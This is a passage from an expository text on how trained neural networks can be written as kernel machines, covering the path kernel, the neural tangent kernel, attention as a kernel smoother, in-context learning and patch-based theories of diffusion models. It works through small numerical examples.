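The loss is a sum over training examples, and a parameter can change the error on example $i$ only by changing the output $f(x_i)$. Let $\ell'_i$ be the slope of that error with respect to the output. A second use of the chain rule gives

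$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}=\sum_i \ell'_i\,\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial w_j}$$

Substitute this into the previous line and swap the order of the two sums:

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\sum_i \ell'_i(t)\,K_t(x,x_i),\qquad K_t(x,x_i)=\sum_j\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_j}\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial w_j}$$

$K_t$ is the tangent kernel, the dot product of the model's gradients at the two inputs. It measures how much adjusting the parameters to fit example $i$ also changes the output for the query. If both outputs depend on the same parameters in the same way, an adjustment changes both alike. If they depend on separate parameters, the kernel is zero and example $i$ has no effect on the query at time $t$.

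Adding up the changes from the start of training to time $T$ gives

$$f_T(x)=f_0(x)-\sum_i\int_0^T \ell'_i(t)\,K_t(x,x_i)\,dt$$

The final prediction is the untrained network's output plus one contribution per training example. For squared error (with the conventional factor of one half), $-\ell'_i$ is the example's current residual. An example therefore contributes a lot when its residual and the tangent kernel between it and the query are both large at the same time during training.

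One more line turns this into the form of a kernel machine. Define the path kernel as the tangent kernel added up over training, $K^{\text{path}}(x,x_i)=\int_0^T K_t(x,x_i)\,dt$, then multiply and divide each contribution by it:

$$f_T(x)=b+\sum_i a_i\,K^{\text{path}}(x,x_i)$$

Here $b$ is the initial output $f_0(x)$, and $a_i$ is the average of $-\ell'_i$ over training, weighted by the tangent kernel. The proof requires the model and the loss to be differentiable, but it holds for any number of layers, however they connect.

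Similarity of gradients can be very different from closeness of inputs. Domingos gives the peaks of a sine wave as an example. In the model $y=w\sin x$, the gradient with respect to $w$ is $\sin x$, so the tangent kernel is 1 for any two peaks, however far apart, and −1 for a peak and the trough next to it.

### The three points again

The model $y=wx$ has a single parameter, so we can carry out every step by hand. Start from $w=0$ and fit the inputs 0, 1 and 2 with labels 0, 1 and 2, using half the squared error. The gradient of the output is just $x$, so the tangent kernel is $x\,x_i$ throughout training. For the query 3, it is 0, 3 and 6. The parameter follows $dw/dt=5(1-w)$, which gives $w=1-e^{-5t}$, and the residual of example $i$ is $x_i e^{-5t}$. Its contribution is

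$$\int_0^\infty 3x_i\cdot x_i e^{-5t}\,dt=\frac{3x_i^2}{5}$$

The three examples contribute 0, 0.6 and 2.4, which add up to the prediction of 3.

Dividing the contributions by the labels gives example weights of 0.6 and 1.2 for inputs 1 and 2. These are the ordinary least-squares weights for a line through the origin, and they don't depend on the labels. The trivial recipe gave the same numbers earlier only because the labels in this data set happen to equal the inputs.

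The coefficients and path kernel are harder to interpret separately. At $t=1$ the path kernel values are 0, 3 and 6, and the coefficients for inputs 1 and 2 are about 0.20 and 0.40. If training continues, the path kernel values for these two inputs grow without limit and their coefficients shrink towards zero, while the product of the two approaches a fixed value. The path kernel values also can't be used as example weights. Multiplying them by the labels and summing gives 15 at $t=1$, but the model predicts 2.98, because training uses the residuals (each label minus the model's current prediction) rather than the labels themselves.

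Getting true example weights for a network trained on squared error requires unrolling those earlier predictions, as Geertsema and Lu do for boosted trees. The same recursion works to the accuracy of the theorem, with the tangent kernel replacing the leaf averages and an extra term for the initial output. As with boosted trees, the weights hold only while the sequence stays fixed, and in most networks the sequence of kernels depends on the labels.

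### Why this is not an ordinary kernel machine

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, use the standard definition of a kernel machine, in which the coefficients and the constant term do not depend on the query and the kernel is symmetric and positive semi-definite. Domingos's formula does not meet this definition because both $a_i$ and $b$ depend on the query $x$, as he acknowledges in a remark after the proof.

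An invented case shows why this matters. Training lasts one unit of time, and one training example has a residual of 1 in the first half and 0.1 in the second. Its tangent kernel with query A is 2 in the first half and 0 in the second, and with query B it is 0 and then 2. The path kernel is 1 for both queries, so by that measure the example is equally similar to both. Yet it contributes 1 to the prediction for A and only 0.1 to the prediction for B. With a third query, the tangent kernel is 2 and then −2. The example contributes 0.9 to that prediction, but the path kernel is 0, so the last line of the proof divides by zero.

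*Can neural networks extrapolate?* therefore recommends stopping a line earlier, at the sum of integrals. It notes that the network's rate of change at any instant is exactly a kernel machine, and that the problem comes from merging those instants into one. Another option, from Domingos, is to move $\ell'_i$ inside the kernel so that every coefficient equals −1. But the similarity score then includes the training error of one of its two inputs, so swapping the inputs changes the score. Bell and colleagues reject a closely related kernel from 2021 for this reason.

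The path kernel also cannot be computed until the network has finished training. Suppose the model is $y=w^2x$, starting from $w=0.5$, with one training example at input 1. Its tangent kernel is $4w^2xx'$, so the similarity of the inputs 1 and 2 is 2 at the start. If the example's label is 1, $w$ ends at 1 and the similarity rises to 8. If the label is 4, $w$ ends at 2 and the similarity rises to 32. The similarity after training therefore depends on the label and cannot be computed from the inputs alone.

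The contributions also depend on where training started, even when the finished model does not. If we fit $y=wx$ to the three points again from $w=0.5$, the fitted line and the prediction of 3 are the same, but the initial output now accounts for 1.5 of the prediction and the examples contribute 0, 0.3 and 1.2. From $w=2$, the initial output is 6 and the examples contribute 0, −0.6 and −2.4. Someone who has only the finished line cannot tell which of these accounts is correct, because each describes a different training run.

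Penalties on the parameters cause a worse problem. Many people train networks with weight decay, a ridge-type penalty that pulls the parameters towards zero. Domingos notes that a penalty adds a term to $b$, and this term belongs to no training example. If we add the penalty $\tfrac52 w^2$ to the three-point problem and start from zero, the parameter settles at 0.5 and the prediction at 1.5. At 0.5 the gradients from the examples and the penalty cancel, but the integrals keep accumulating both. By $t=10$ the examples have contributed 0, 15.15 and 60.6, and the penalty −74.25. By $t=20$ the contribution of input 2 has reached 120.6, although the prediction hasn't changed. The ridge weights for the same fitted line give contributions of 0, 0.3 and 1.2. The theorem holds exactly in all these cases, but a contribution of 120.6 does little to explain a prediction of 1.5.

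### Steps of finite size

Real training takes steps of finite size. Domingos argues that the smooth curve is usually a good approximation, because the learning rate has to be small to keep training stable, and he leaves open what happens otherwise. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* replaces the integral by a sum over the $S$ steps actually taken, with learning rates $\epsilon_s$:

$$f_S(x)=f_0(x)-\sum_i\sum_{s=0}^{S-1}\epsilon_s\,\ell'_i(s)\,K_s(x,x_i)+O\!\left(\sum_s\epsilon_s^2\right)$$

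The last term means that the error is at most a constant times the sum of the squared learning rates. For linear regression the error is zero, because the model's gradients never change. For a fixed training time (the number of steps times the learning rate), halving the learning rate halves the bound. This is reassuring for short runs with tiny steps, but ten thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.01 give a bound of 1 times an unknown constant, which guarantees very little.

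The error arises because the query's gradient changes during a step. In the earlier example, $y=w^2x$ at $w=0.5$, take a training example with input 1 and label 1, and a learning rate of 0.1. One step moves the parameter to 0.575 and raises the prediction for the query 2 from 0.5 to 0.66125. The formula gives 0.65 because it uses the query's gradient at the start of the step, which is 2. The gradient rises to 2.3 by the end of the step, and using the average of the two, 2.15, gives the exact value of 0.66125.

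Bell and colleagues build their exact path kernel on this observation. A step of gradient descent moves the parameters along a straight line, in a direction that depends only on the training gradients at the start of the step. They therefore keep the training gradients fixed and average the query's gradient along the line. The change in the prediction over one step is then exactly

$$-\epsilon\sum_i \ell'_i(s)\left(\int_0^1\nabla f(x;w_s(u))\,du\right)\cdot\nabla f(x_i;w_s)$$

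where $w_s(u)$ runs from the old parameters to the new ones as $u$ goes from 0 to 1. Adding up the steps gives the whole trained model with no error term. The same algebra covers training on random subsets of the data.

The formula treats the query and the training example differently, so it isn't symmetric. Bell and colleagues restore symmetry by tagging each input as a training input or not, and using the tag to choose the kind of gradient. This is legitimate, but the same input can get different scores as a training example and as a query, and the resulting function need not be continuous.

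The result so far is a sum of kernel machines, one for each training step. The sum reduces to a single kernel machine if each example's $\ell'_i$ stays constant throughout training. This holds for the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use, provided one treats the logarithm of each class probability as the model's output. The loss is then minus the output for the correct class, so its slope is always −1. (Domingos takes the probability $p_i$ itself as the output, and gets a slope of $-1/p_i$, which changes during training.) A well-fitted example still loses influence as training goes on, but this now happens through the kernel, because the gradient of a log-probability shrinks as the probability approaches one.

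The initial output must also be the same for every query, which Bell and colleagues ensured by setting the last layer's parameters to zero before training. Meeting all these conditions takes a lot of computation. They saved the network's parameters at every training step and reloaded each version to compute a gradient for every training example. For images of handwritten digits, they also averaged the query's gradient over 200 points within each step.

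*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (Bell, 2024) later dropped both the restriction on the loss and the tags. The resulting formula is exact for any differentiable loss and doesn't introduce the discontinuity. But it isn't symmetric, so it isn't strictly a kernel, although Bell calls it the generalized exact path kernel. The exact results therefore give either a true kernel machine under special conditions or a general formula that only resembles one.

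### Random batches, momentum and Adam

Most networks learn from small random batches of examples, which makes the path of the parameters noisy. Domingos accounts for batches by counting an example only at the steps whose batch contains it. Practitioners also rarely use plain gradient descent. Momentum makes each step depend partly on earlier ones, with older steps counting less. RMSprop divides each parameter's step by the recent typical size of its gradient. Adam, a very common choice for large networks, combines the two methods.

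In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) extend the theorem to all these methods. They replace the jagged path with a continuous random process that has nearly the same statistics, then apply the chain rule along it. The result describes the output averaged over the random choice of batches, and it does not require the learning rate to approach zero. Morel (2026) collects the formulas in *An Interpolation Perspective on Neural Network Generalization*. In the table, $\eta$ is the learning rate.

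| Training method | Score that links query and example | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Random batches | Tangent kernel along the noisy path | $O(\eta)$ |
| Momentum | Query's gradient now, times the example's gradient at earlier moments, with older moments counting less | $O(\eta)$ |
| RMSprop | Tangent kernel with each parameter rescaled by its recent gradient size | $O(\eta)$ |
| Adam | Both changes together | $O(\sqrt\eta)$ |

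The error for Adam shrinks slowly. Making the learning rate a hundred times smaller reduces the bound only tenfold. With momentum, the score compares two gradients from different moments, so swapping the query and the example generally changes it. The assumptions also exclude ReLU, the widely used activation function $\max(0,z)$, because of its kink at zero. (An activation function is the non-linear function that each unit of a network applies to its input.)

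Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*, calculate the next correction, which leaves an error of order $\eta^2$. A finite step keeps going in its original direction while the slope beneath it changes, so the correction depends on the curvature of the loss. For plain gradient descent it adds a second sum over the training examples, multiplied by $\eta/2$, in which the score is

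$$K^{\text{cur}}_t(x,x_i)=\nabla f(x)^\top H_t\,\nabla f(x_i)$$

and $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Directions in which the loss curves sharply count for more. Guo and colleagues call this a kernel, but a network's loss can curve downwards in some directions, and then an input can get a negative score with itself, which a positive semi-definite kernel never allows.

Random batches add another term, $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\,\mathbb E\int \mathrm{tr}(\nabla^2 f(x)\,\Sigma)\,dt$, where $\Sigma$ measures how much the batch gradients vary and $\nabla^2 f(x)$ is the curvature of the prediction. This term contains no residual and no similarity between the query and an example. At this level of accuracy, part of the prediction therefore comes from the randomness of training and does not fit the kernel form.

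Since these results concern averages over training runs, Morel also gives a bound on how far a single run can differ from the average. The bound shrinks as the learning rate decreases but grows exponentially with training time, so it is most useful for short runs.

### Very wide networks

The difficulties with the path kernel arise because the tangent kernel changes during training. If the tangent kernel stayed constant, $a_i$ would be a plain average of the example's residuals and would not depend on the query.

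In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) found a setting where this happens. Their networks are fully connected, meaning that every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer. The starting parameters are random draws from a normal distribution, and each layer of $n$ units scales its output by $1/\sqrt n$. In the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, the tangent kernel at the start of training doesn't depend on the random draw, and it stays constant during training. Their proof assumes a smooth activation function, though they expect the result to hold more generally.

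This happens because of the scaling. In a very wide layer, so many parameters move together that each has to move only slightly for the network to fit the data. The individual units therefore hardly change, and neither do the gradients.

One can also compute the limiting kernel without training anything. Let $\Sigma^{(l)}(x,x')$ be the covariance between the outputs for two inputs in an untrained network of depth $l$, taken over random draws of the parameters, and let $\dot\Sigma^{(l)}$ be the matching quantity with the activation function replaced by its derivative. The kernel $\Theta$ starts as $\Theta^{(1)}=\Sigma^{(1)}$, and each additional layer updates it:

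$$\Theta^{(l+1)}(x,x')=\Theta^{(l)}(x,x')\,\dot\Sigma^{(l+1)}(x,x')+\Sigma^{(l+1)}(x,x')$$

The second term represents learning in the last layer, and the first represents learning in the layers below it.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, show that such a network behaves like its own straight-line approximation around the starting parameters. For squared error they solve the training equations completely. Let $\Theta$ also stand for the matrix of kernel scores among the training inputs, $\Theta(x,X)$ for the row of scores between the query and those inputs, and $f_0(X)$ for the initial outputs on them. After training for time $t$ with learning rate $\eta$, the prediction is

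$$f_t(x)=A_t(x)\,y+\big[f_0(x)-A_t(x)f_0(X)\big],\qquad A_t(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta\Theta t}\big)$$

The row $A_t(x)$ holds the example weights, which don't depend on the labels. Except for the term in square brackets, which comes from the random initial output, the network is a linear smoother. As training time grows, the exponential goes to zero and the weights become those of kernel ridge regression with no penalty, so they can be negative and needn't sum to one.

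Stopping early has an effect much like a ridge penalty. In the model $y=wx$, whose kernel is constant at any width, stopping halfway at $w=0.5$ gives the weights 0, 0.3 and 0.6 for the query 3, as does a ridge penalty of $\lambda=5$. The match is not exact with more parameters, but Jacot and colleagues show that training fits the strongest patterns in the kernel first, so stopping early leaves out the weaker ones.

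This result comes closest of the neural network results to practical equivalence, because the kernel is available before training and gives the correct response to new labels. But a fixed kernel also rules out feature learning, in which training changes which inputs the network treats as similar. Large width alone doesn't make the kernel fixed. Lee and colleagues point to other work on networks with one hidden layer that scales outputs by $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$ and needs a different description of training. How closely networks of realistic width follow the fixed kernel has to be measured experimentally.

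### Infinitely deep classifiers

Some networks become literal nearest-neighbour rules when their depth, as well as their width, goes to infinity. In *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022) study binary classifiers that predict a label, +1 or −1, from the sign of the network's output. They first take the width to infinity, which gives a kernel machine with the tangent kernel, and then let the number of layers grow.

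Two averages determine the outcome: $A$, the mean of the activation function $\phi(z)$, and $A'$, the mean of its slope $\phi'(z)$, where $z$ is a standard normal random variable.

| Activation function | $A$ | $A'$ | Resulting classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$ | 0 | 0 | One nearest neighbour |
| $(z^3+(\sqrt6-3)z)/\sqrt{12}$ | 0 | 0.71 | Singular kernel, with $\alpha=2$ |
| ReLU, $\max(0,z)$ | 0.40 | 0.50 | Majority vote |

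When both averages are zero, the kernel score of every other training example becomes vanishingly small compared with that of the nearest one, so the network predicts the nearest example's label. When $A$ isn't zero, every training example usually ends up equally similar to the query. The network then predicts the more common class in the training set for every query.

When $A$ is zero but $A'$ isn't, the score approaches a singular kernel, which is roughly $1/d^{\alpha}$ for two inputs at distance $d$ and goes to infinity as $d$ goes to zero. The classifier takes the sign of the sum of the labels weighted by these scores, so it behaves like a nearest-neighbour rule when $\alpha$ is large and like a majority vote when $\alpha$ is small. Suppose the query has a positive example at distance 0.5 and two negative ones at distance 1. With $\alpha=2$, the positive example scores 4 against a total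 of 2 for the negatives, and the prediction is positive. With $\alpha=0.5$, it scores 1.41 against 2, and the prediction is negative.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that the classifier approaches the lowest possible error rate as the training set grows if $\alpha$ equals the dimension of the data. The cubic function in the table meets this condition in two dimensions, and they show how to construct a suitable function for any other dimension. Neither the nearest-neighbour rule nor the majority vote is optimal in general.

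In the singular-kernel case, the network weights labels by non-negative similarities that depend only on the inputs. A kernel machine normally also corrects for overlap between the training examples, which is the source of the negative weights in kernel ridge regression. In this case the correction disappears, because in a very deep network each example's similarity to itself is far larger than its similarity to any other example.

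The theorem holds only under narrow conditions, however. The inputs must lie on the part of a sphere where every coordinate is non-negative, the network has no bias terms (the constants that units normally add to their inputs), and the analysis leaves out the random initial output, which amounts to averaging infinitely many networks. In the nearest-neighbour and singular-kernel cases, the network's actual outputs shrink to zero, so the result is useless for regression. The one activation function in the table that is in common use leads to a classifier that ignores the query. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a working ReLU network is a nearest-neighbour rule.

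### The last layer on its own

A simpler reduction applies to networks of ordinary size. Many networks end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn an input $x$ into a row of numbers $\varphi(x)$, its learned features, and the last layer multiplies these by coefficients $\beta$ and adds them up. Suppose that training uses squared error with a ridge penalty $\lambda$ on $\beta$, and that $\beta$ has reached its optimum for the features as they now stand. Then $\beta$ is by definition the solution of a ridge regression on those features. With $\Phi$ for the matrix of features of all the training inputs, the ridge identity gives

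$$f(x)=\varphi(x)\,\Phi'(\Phi\Phi'+\lambda I)^{-1}y$$

Everything to the left of $y$ is a row of example weights. The formula is exact for a network of any width and depth, trained by any method, as long as the last layer has reached its optimum, even if the other layers have not. With the features held fixed, the penalised loss has a single minimum in $\beta$, so the last layer is at its optimum when the slope in $\beta$ is zero. A network that stopped training early won't quite satisfy this condition, but refitting the last layer afterwards will satisfy it, though this changes the model slightly.

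The penalty matters because networks often have more features than training examples, and without it many different last layers fit the data equally well. Gradient descent can reach different ones from different starting values, in which case the labels alone don't determine the prediction.

Suppose training on the three points has produced a network with a single feature, $\max(0,x-1)$. The inputs 0, 1 and 2 have feature values 0, 0 and 1, and the query 3 has the value 2. With $\lambda=1$, the example weights are 0, 0 and 1, so the network predicts 2, the label of input 2, as the one-neighbour rule does. At the query 5, though, the weight on input 2 doubles and the prediction is 4. If the feature had been $x$ itself, the same formula would have given weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 at the query 3.

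This reduction is closely related to the tangent kernel. The gradient of the output with respect to $\beta$ is $\varphi(x)$, so the dot product of two inputs' features is the last layer's contribution to the tangent kernel. Lee and colleagues note that when only the last layer is trained, the network is identical to its straight-line approximation at any width.

Unlike Domingos's formula, the last-layer formula requires no record of training, and its weights do not depend on how the network reached its final state, because it takes the features as given. Those features were learned from the same labels, so the weights correctly predict the effect of changing a label and refitting the last layer, but not what happens if the whole network is retrained and learns different features.

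## Averaging inside transformers and image generators

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, compute weighted averages in a step called attention. However, attention averages over the text the model is processing, while the formulas for trained networks so far add up contributions from training examples. Some image generators come much closer to averaging their training data, and for these an averaging formula can predict the images a trained network will produce.

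### Attention as a kernel smoother

A transformer splits its input text, the context, into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, which is a list of numbers. Attention then updates each vector using the others. It multiplies the vectors by three matrices of learned parameters, which gives every token a query, a key and a value. For a token with query $q$, the output is

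$$\sum_j \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}\,v_j$$

where $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of token $j$, and $d$ is the length of the keys. Taking exponentials and dividing by their total is known as the softmax.

Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, pointed out that this is a kernel smoother. Shalizi reached the same conclusion independently in *“Attention”, “Transformers”, in Neural Network “Large Language Models”*, and later credited them with what seems to be the first published statement of it. The terms match as follows:

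| Kernel smoother | Attention |
|---|---|
| New input | Query of the token being updated |
| Training inputs | Keys of the tokens in the context |
| Training labels | Values of the tokens in the context |
| Kernel $K(x,x_i)$ | $\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)$ |

Suppose a context has three tokens with keys 0, 1 and 2, each token's value equals its key, and the query is 3. The scores are $e^0=1$, $e^3\approx20.1$ and $e^6\approx403.4$. Dividing by their total gives weights of 0.002, 0.047 and 0.950, and the output is 1.95. The Gaussian kernel smoother gave 1.79 for the same numbers.

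The two differ because a dot product is not a distance. We can split the score into three factors (leaving out $\sqrt d$, which is 1 here):

$$\exp(q\cdot k)=\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12\|q-k\|^2\big)\,\exp\!\big(\tfrac12\|k\|^2\big)\,\exp\!\big(\tfrac12\|q\|^2\big)$$

The last factor is the same for every key, so it cancels, leaving a Gaussian kernel multiplied by a factor that grows with the key's length. *DiScoFormer* (2025) proves a general version of this and notes that attention is exactly Gaussian smoothing when all the keys have the same length. When they don't, a more distant key can get more weight than the nearest one. With the query 1, the keys 0, 1 and 2 get weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the key 2 gets most of the weight even though the key 1 is identical to the query.

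Attention's similarity score also isn't symmetric, because queries and keys come from different matrices. Tsai and colleagues tested whether this matters by making the two matrices equal. On German-English translation, the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) fell only from 33.98 to 33.78. On predicting Wikipedia text, the error measure improved slightly, from 24.10 to 24.01. A Gaussian kernel did about as well as the usual one. With the plain dot product, which can be negative, training did not converge. *A Coulomb Particle Model for Learning Kernel Attention in Transformers* (2026) likewise treats the softmax as one choice among many positive kernels. The kernel view has therefore been useful for designing attention.

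Describing attention as averaging reveals much less about what a particular trained model treats as similar. Shalizi shows that one can transform all the token vectors, change the matrices to compensate, and get exactly the same averaging weights. The learned matrices therefore can't be interpreted on their own.

More importantly, none of the items that attention averages is a training example. As Shalizi notes, a language model doesn't keep its training text for comparison. Deleting a sentence from the prompt removes its tokens from the sum, but deleting one from the training data and retraining changes the matrices in ways we can't calculate from the attention formula. The path kernel does assign a contribution to every training example, so it is a different reduction from attention, even for the same transformer.

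### What else a transformer does

A weighted average ignores the order of its items, so transformers need to add information about each token's position. When Tsai and colleagues removed this information throughout their translation model, its BLEU score fell from 34.71 to 14.47. Language models also apply a mask, which restricts each token's average to that token and earlier ones.

Each layer runs several attention steps, called heads, in parallel with different matrices. It then joins their outputs and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. Shalizi points out that this allows any linear combination of the heads' outputs, not just an average. For example, suppose one head outputs 1.95, as above, and another weights all three tokens equally and outputs 1. Twice the first minus the second is 2.90, which is larger than any of the tokens' values.

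A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately and non-linearly. The layer also adds its input back to its output and rescales the vectors. The next layer repeats these steps with new matrices. From the second layer on, the keys and values depend non-linearly on the whole visible context, so the attention weights in a late layer don't show how much each original word contributed to the final prediction.

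### Least squares as attention

Goulet Coulombe (2025), in *Ordinary Least Squares as an Attention Mechanism*, makes the connection in the other direction. He rewrites least squares, the oldest method in this story, as a restricted form of attention. The proof starts from the usual formula $x(X'X)^{-1}X'y$ and splits the matrix in the middle. Write $X'X=U\Lambda U'$, where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of unit length and $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix. With $W=U\Lambda^{-1/2}$, the inverse of $X'X$ is $WW'$, and the prediction becomes

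$$\hat f(x)=(xW)(XW)'\,y$$

The encoded new input $xW$ is the query, the rows of $XW$ are the keys, and the training labels are the values. The weights are the dot products of the query with the keys, without a softmax.

For a line through the origin fitted to the three-point data, $X'X$ is 5 and $W$ is $1/\sqrt5$. The input 3 becomes the query $3/\sqrt5$, and the keys are 0, $1/\sqrt5$ and $2/\sqrt5$. Their dot products with the query are 0, 0.6 and 1.2, which are the least-squares weights, and the prediction is 3. If we restore the softmax with the same query and keys, the weights become 0.16, 0.30 and 0.54, and the prediction falls to 1.38 because it must now be a weighted average of the training outputs.

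The encoding $W$ makes the features uncorrelated across the training examples and puts them on the same scale. If two surveyors measured the floor area of every house and their figures almost always agreed, raw dot products would count the same resemblance twice. The encoding prevents this. Goulet Coulombe also shows that one can find $W$ by choosing the encoding that minimises the squared prediction error, so fitting a regression is the same as learning a similarity measure.

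This attention module averages over training labels only because its context is the training set. In a language model, the values are learned vectors, and the tokens don't come with known outcomes. The proof therefore helps people who know regression understand attention, but it doesn't show that language models perform regression.

### Examples in a prompt

Some prompts contain labelled examples. A user can list several film reviews, each marked positive or negative, and end with an unmarked one. A language model continuing the text often supplies the correct label, although none of its parameters change. This is called in-context learning.

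Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose in *In-Context Learning of Large Language Models Explained as Kernel Regression* that the model averages the labels in the prompt, weighting each label by how similar its review is to the last review. They support this with a theorem and an experiment.

The theorem concerns an ideal predictor that applies Bayes' rule to the prompt using the known statistics of the training text. It assumes that hidden Markov models generated the text, so each token depends on an unseen state that changes at random from one token to the next. It also assumes that the tasks are easy enough to tell apart and that the prompt doesn't differ too much from the training text. Given enough examples, the ideal predictor's most probable answer is the label that scores highest in a formula with the form of a kernel smoother. However, the kernel is a rescaled dot product and can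 be negative, so the weighted sum isn't necessarily an average. The theorem also doesn't show that a trained transformer uses this formula. Han and colleagues argue only that it would be a convenient one, since a single attention layer could compute something similar.

The experiment used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, 28 layers and 16 heads per layer, on a set of film reviews. Much of the attention at the end of the prompt fell on the example labels. The researchers then averaged the labels by hand, using each head's attention weights. For some heads in layers 16 to 21, the result matched the model's answer up to 89.2% of the time and the true label up to 86.4% of the time.

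These figures are less impressive than they look. The model was right on 89.6% of reviews. With only two possible labels, a second classifier that was right on 86.4% would agree with it on about 79% of reviews even if their mistakes were unrelated. The 89.2% is also the best result among 448 heads, though it's still well above 79%, so the weights of those heads do carry information about the model's answer. But getting the weights requires running the model, and the match doesn't show that the model's answer depends on those heads. Testing that would require changing the heads and seeing whether the answer changes.

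The theory explains why examples similar to the new input help most, since they act like a narrower bandwidth. Han and colleagues also list two known facts that it can't explain. Reordering the examples can change a model's answer, though a weighted average doesn't depend on order. And models often still perform well when someone replaces the labels in the prompt with random ones, which should ruin an average of those labels.

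Other researchers had proposed that transformers carry out gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Han and colleagues object that most of this work used linear toy problems, and often models trained specially for them. Later results mainly show what attention can compute. Goulet Coulombe describes a 2024 study by Marion and co-authors in which an attention layer can find the one input token that determines the answer and perform the regression. *DiScoFormer* proves that attention can carry out kernel density estimation on a sample in the context. This classical method estimates how common different values are by smoothing over the sample. Neither result shows which procedure a large language model has learned from ordinary text.

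### The perfect denoiser

Many image generators are diffusion models. Training adds random noise to every pixel of a training image and adjusts a network to estimate the original image from the noisy one, repeating this for many images and noise levels. Generation starts from pure noise. Each step moves the pixels a little towards the network's estimate of the clean image, at lower and lower noise levels, until no noise remains.

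We can work out exactly what a perfect network would do. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the training images and $z=x_i+\sigma\varepsilon$ the noisy one, where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ is the noise level. Training minimises the squared error between the estimate and the original. For squared error, the best estimate is always the mean of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. Every training image was equally likely to be the original, and the probability that noise turns $x_i$ into $z$ is proportional to $\exp(-\|z-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. By Bayes' rule, the perfect denoiser is

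$$D^*(z)=\sum_i \frac{\exp(-\|z-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2)}{\sum_j \exp(-\|z-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)}\,x_i$$

This is the Gaussian kernel smoother again. The noise level is the bandwidth, and the labels are whole training images.

If the three data points are single-pixel images with brightness 0, 1 and 2, the estimate for a noisy pixel of brightness 3 at a noise level of 1 is again 1.79. At a noise level of 0.5, the brightest image gets 99.8% of the weight, and the estimate is almost 2. As the noise goes to zero, the smoother becomes one-nearest-neighbour prediction.

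Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe how each step towards the closest training image increases that image's weight, so the next step moves even more directly towards it. The process ends at a single training image, so a network that achieved its training goal perfectly could only reproduce its training images.

Trained networks produce new images, so they must fall short of that goal, and they do so in surprisingly similar ways. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026) note in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* that networks with different designs often generate nearly identical images from the same starting noise, even when trained on separate parts of the data set. This suggests that a formula might predict the images.

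### From whole images to patches

Kamb and Ganguli looked for such a formula in two restrictions that come from the design of convolutional networks. Each output pixel depends only on a limited window of the input around it (locality), and the network applies the same operations everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output (translation symmetry). They derived the best possible denoiser that obeys both restrictions.

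With locality alone, every pixel $p$ gets its own set of weights, which depend only on the patch $\Omega_p$ around it:

$$D(z)_p=\sum_i w_i(p)\,x_{i,p},\qquad w_i(p)\propto\exp\!\big(-\|z_{\Omega_p}-x_{i,\Omega_p}\|^2/2\sigma^2\big)$$

Here $x_{i,p}$ is pixel $p$ of training image $i$. One corner of the new image can therefore follow one training image while another corner follows a different one. If we add translation symmetry, the sum runs over patches from every position in every training image. (Near the edges the symmetry breaks, because these networks pad images with zeros. A patch that includes padding can match only training patches with the same padding.)

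Once the noise is gone, each pixel equals the central pixel of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic. In their simplest example, the training set is one black image and one white image. The perfect denoiser can produce only those two images, but with 3 × 3-pixel patches, the local version can produce any of the enormous number of black-and-white patterns in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it.

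To test the formula, they gave it and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the two images pixel by pixel. The table shows the median $r^2$ over 100 images, where 1 means a perfect match.

| Trained network | Training images | Patch average | Whole-image average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | CIFAR-10, small photographs | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| ResNet | CelebA, faces | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| U-Net | CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
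| U-Net | CelebA | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| U-Net | FashionMNIST, clothing | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| U-Net with attention | CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The last column matters because even the wrong formula scores 0.80 on clothing. The gap is much wider for photographs and faces. For the faces drawn by the U-Net, the version that compares patches only at the same position matched best, presumably because eyes and mouths nearly always appear in the same places.

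The formula also reproduces the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on images of clothing sometimes draw trousers with three legs, and the patch average often does too when it starts from the same noise. In the final steps, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so distant parts of the image can each turn into a trouser leg without any information about how many legs there are elsewhere. Kamb and Ganguli also changed how a network treats the edges of images, so that its window wraps around to the opposite side. The matching change to the formula predicted the new outputs with an $r^2$ of 0.94 for photographs and 0.77 for handwritten digits.

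Attention's averaging formula can't produce predictions like these. It holds for any matrices, including the random ones a transformer starts with, so no output could ever contradict it. The patch formula fixes its similarity measure, the squared difference between pixels, without reference to any trained network. One can compute its image before seeing the network's, and the comparison could have gone badly, as it did for the whole-image average. (Morel shows that diffusion networks also have a path-kernel form, but that requires a record of the network's own training.)

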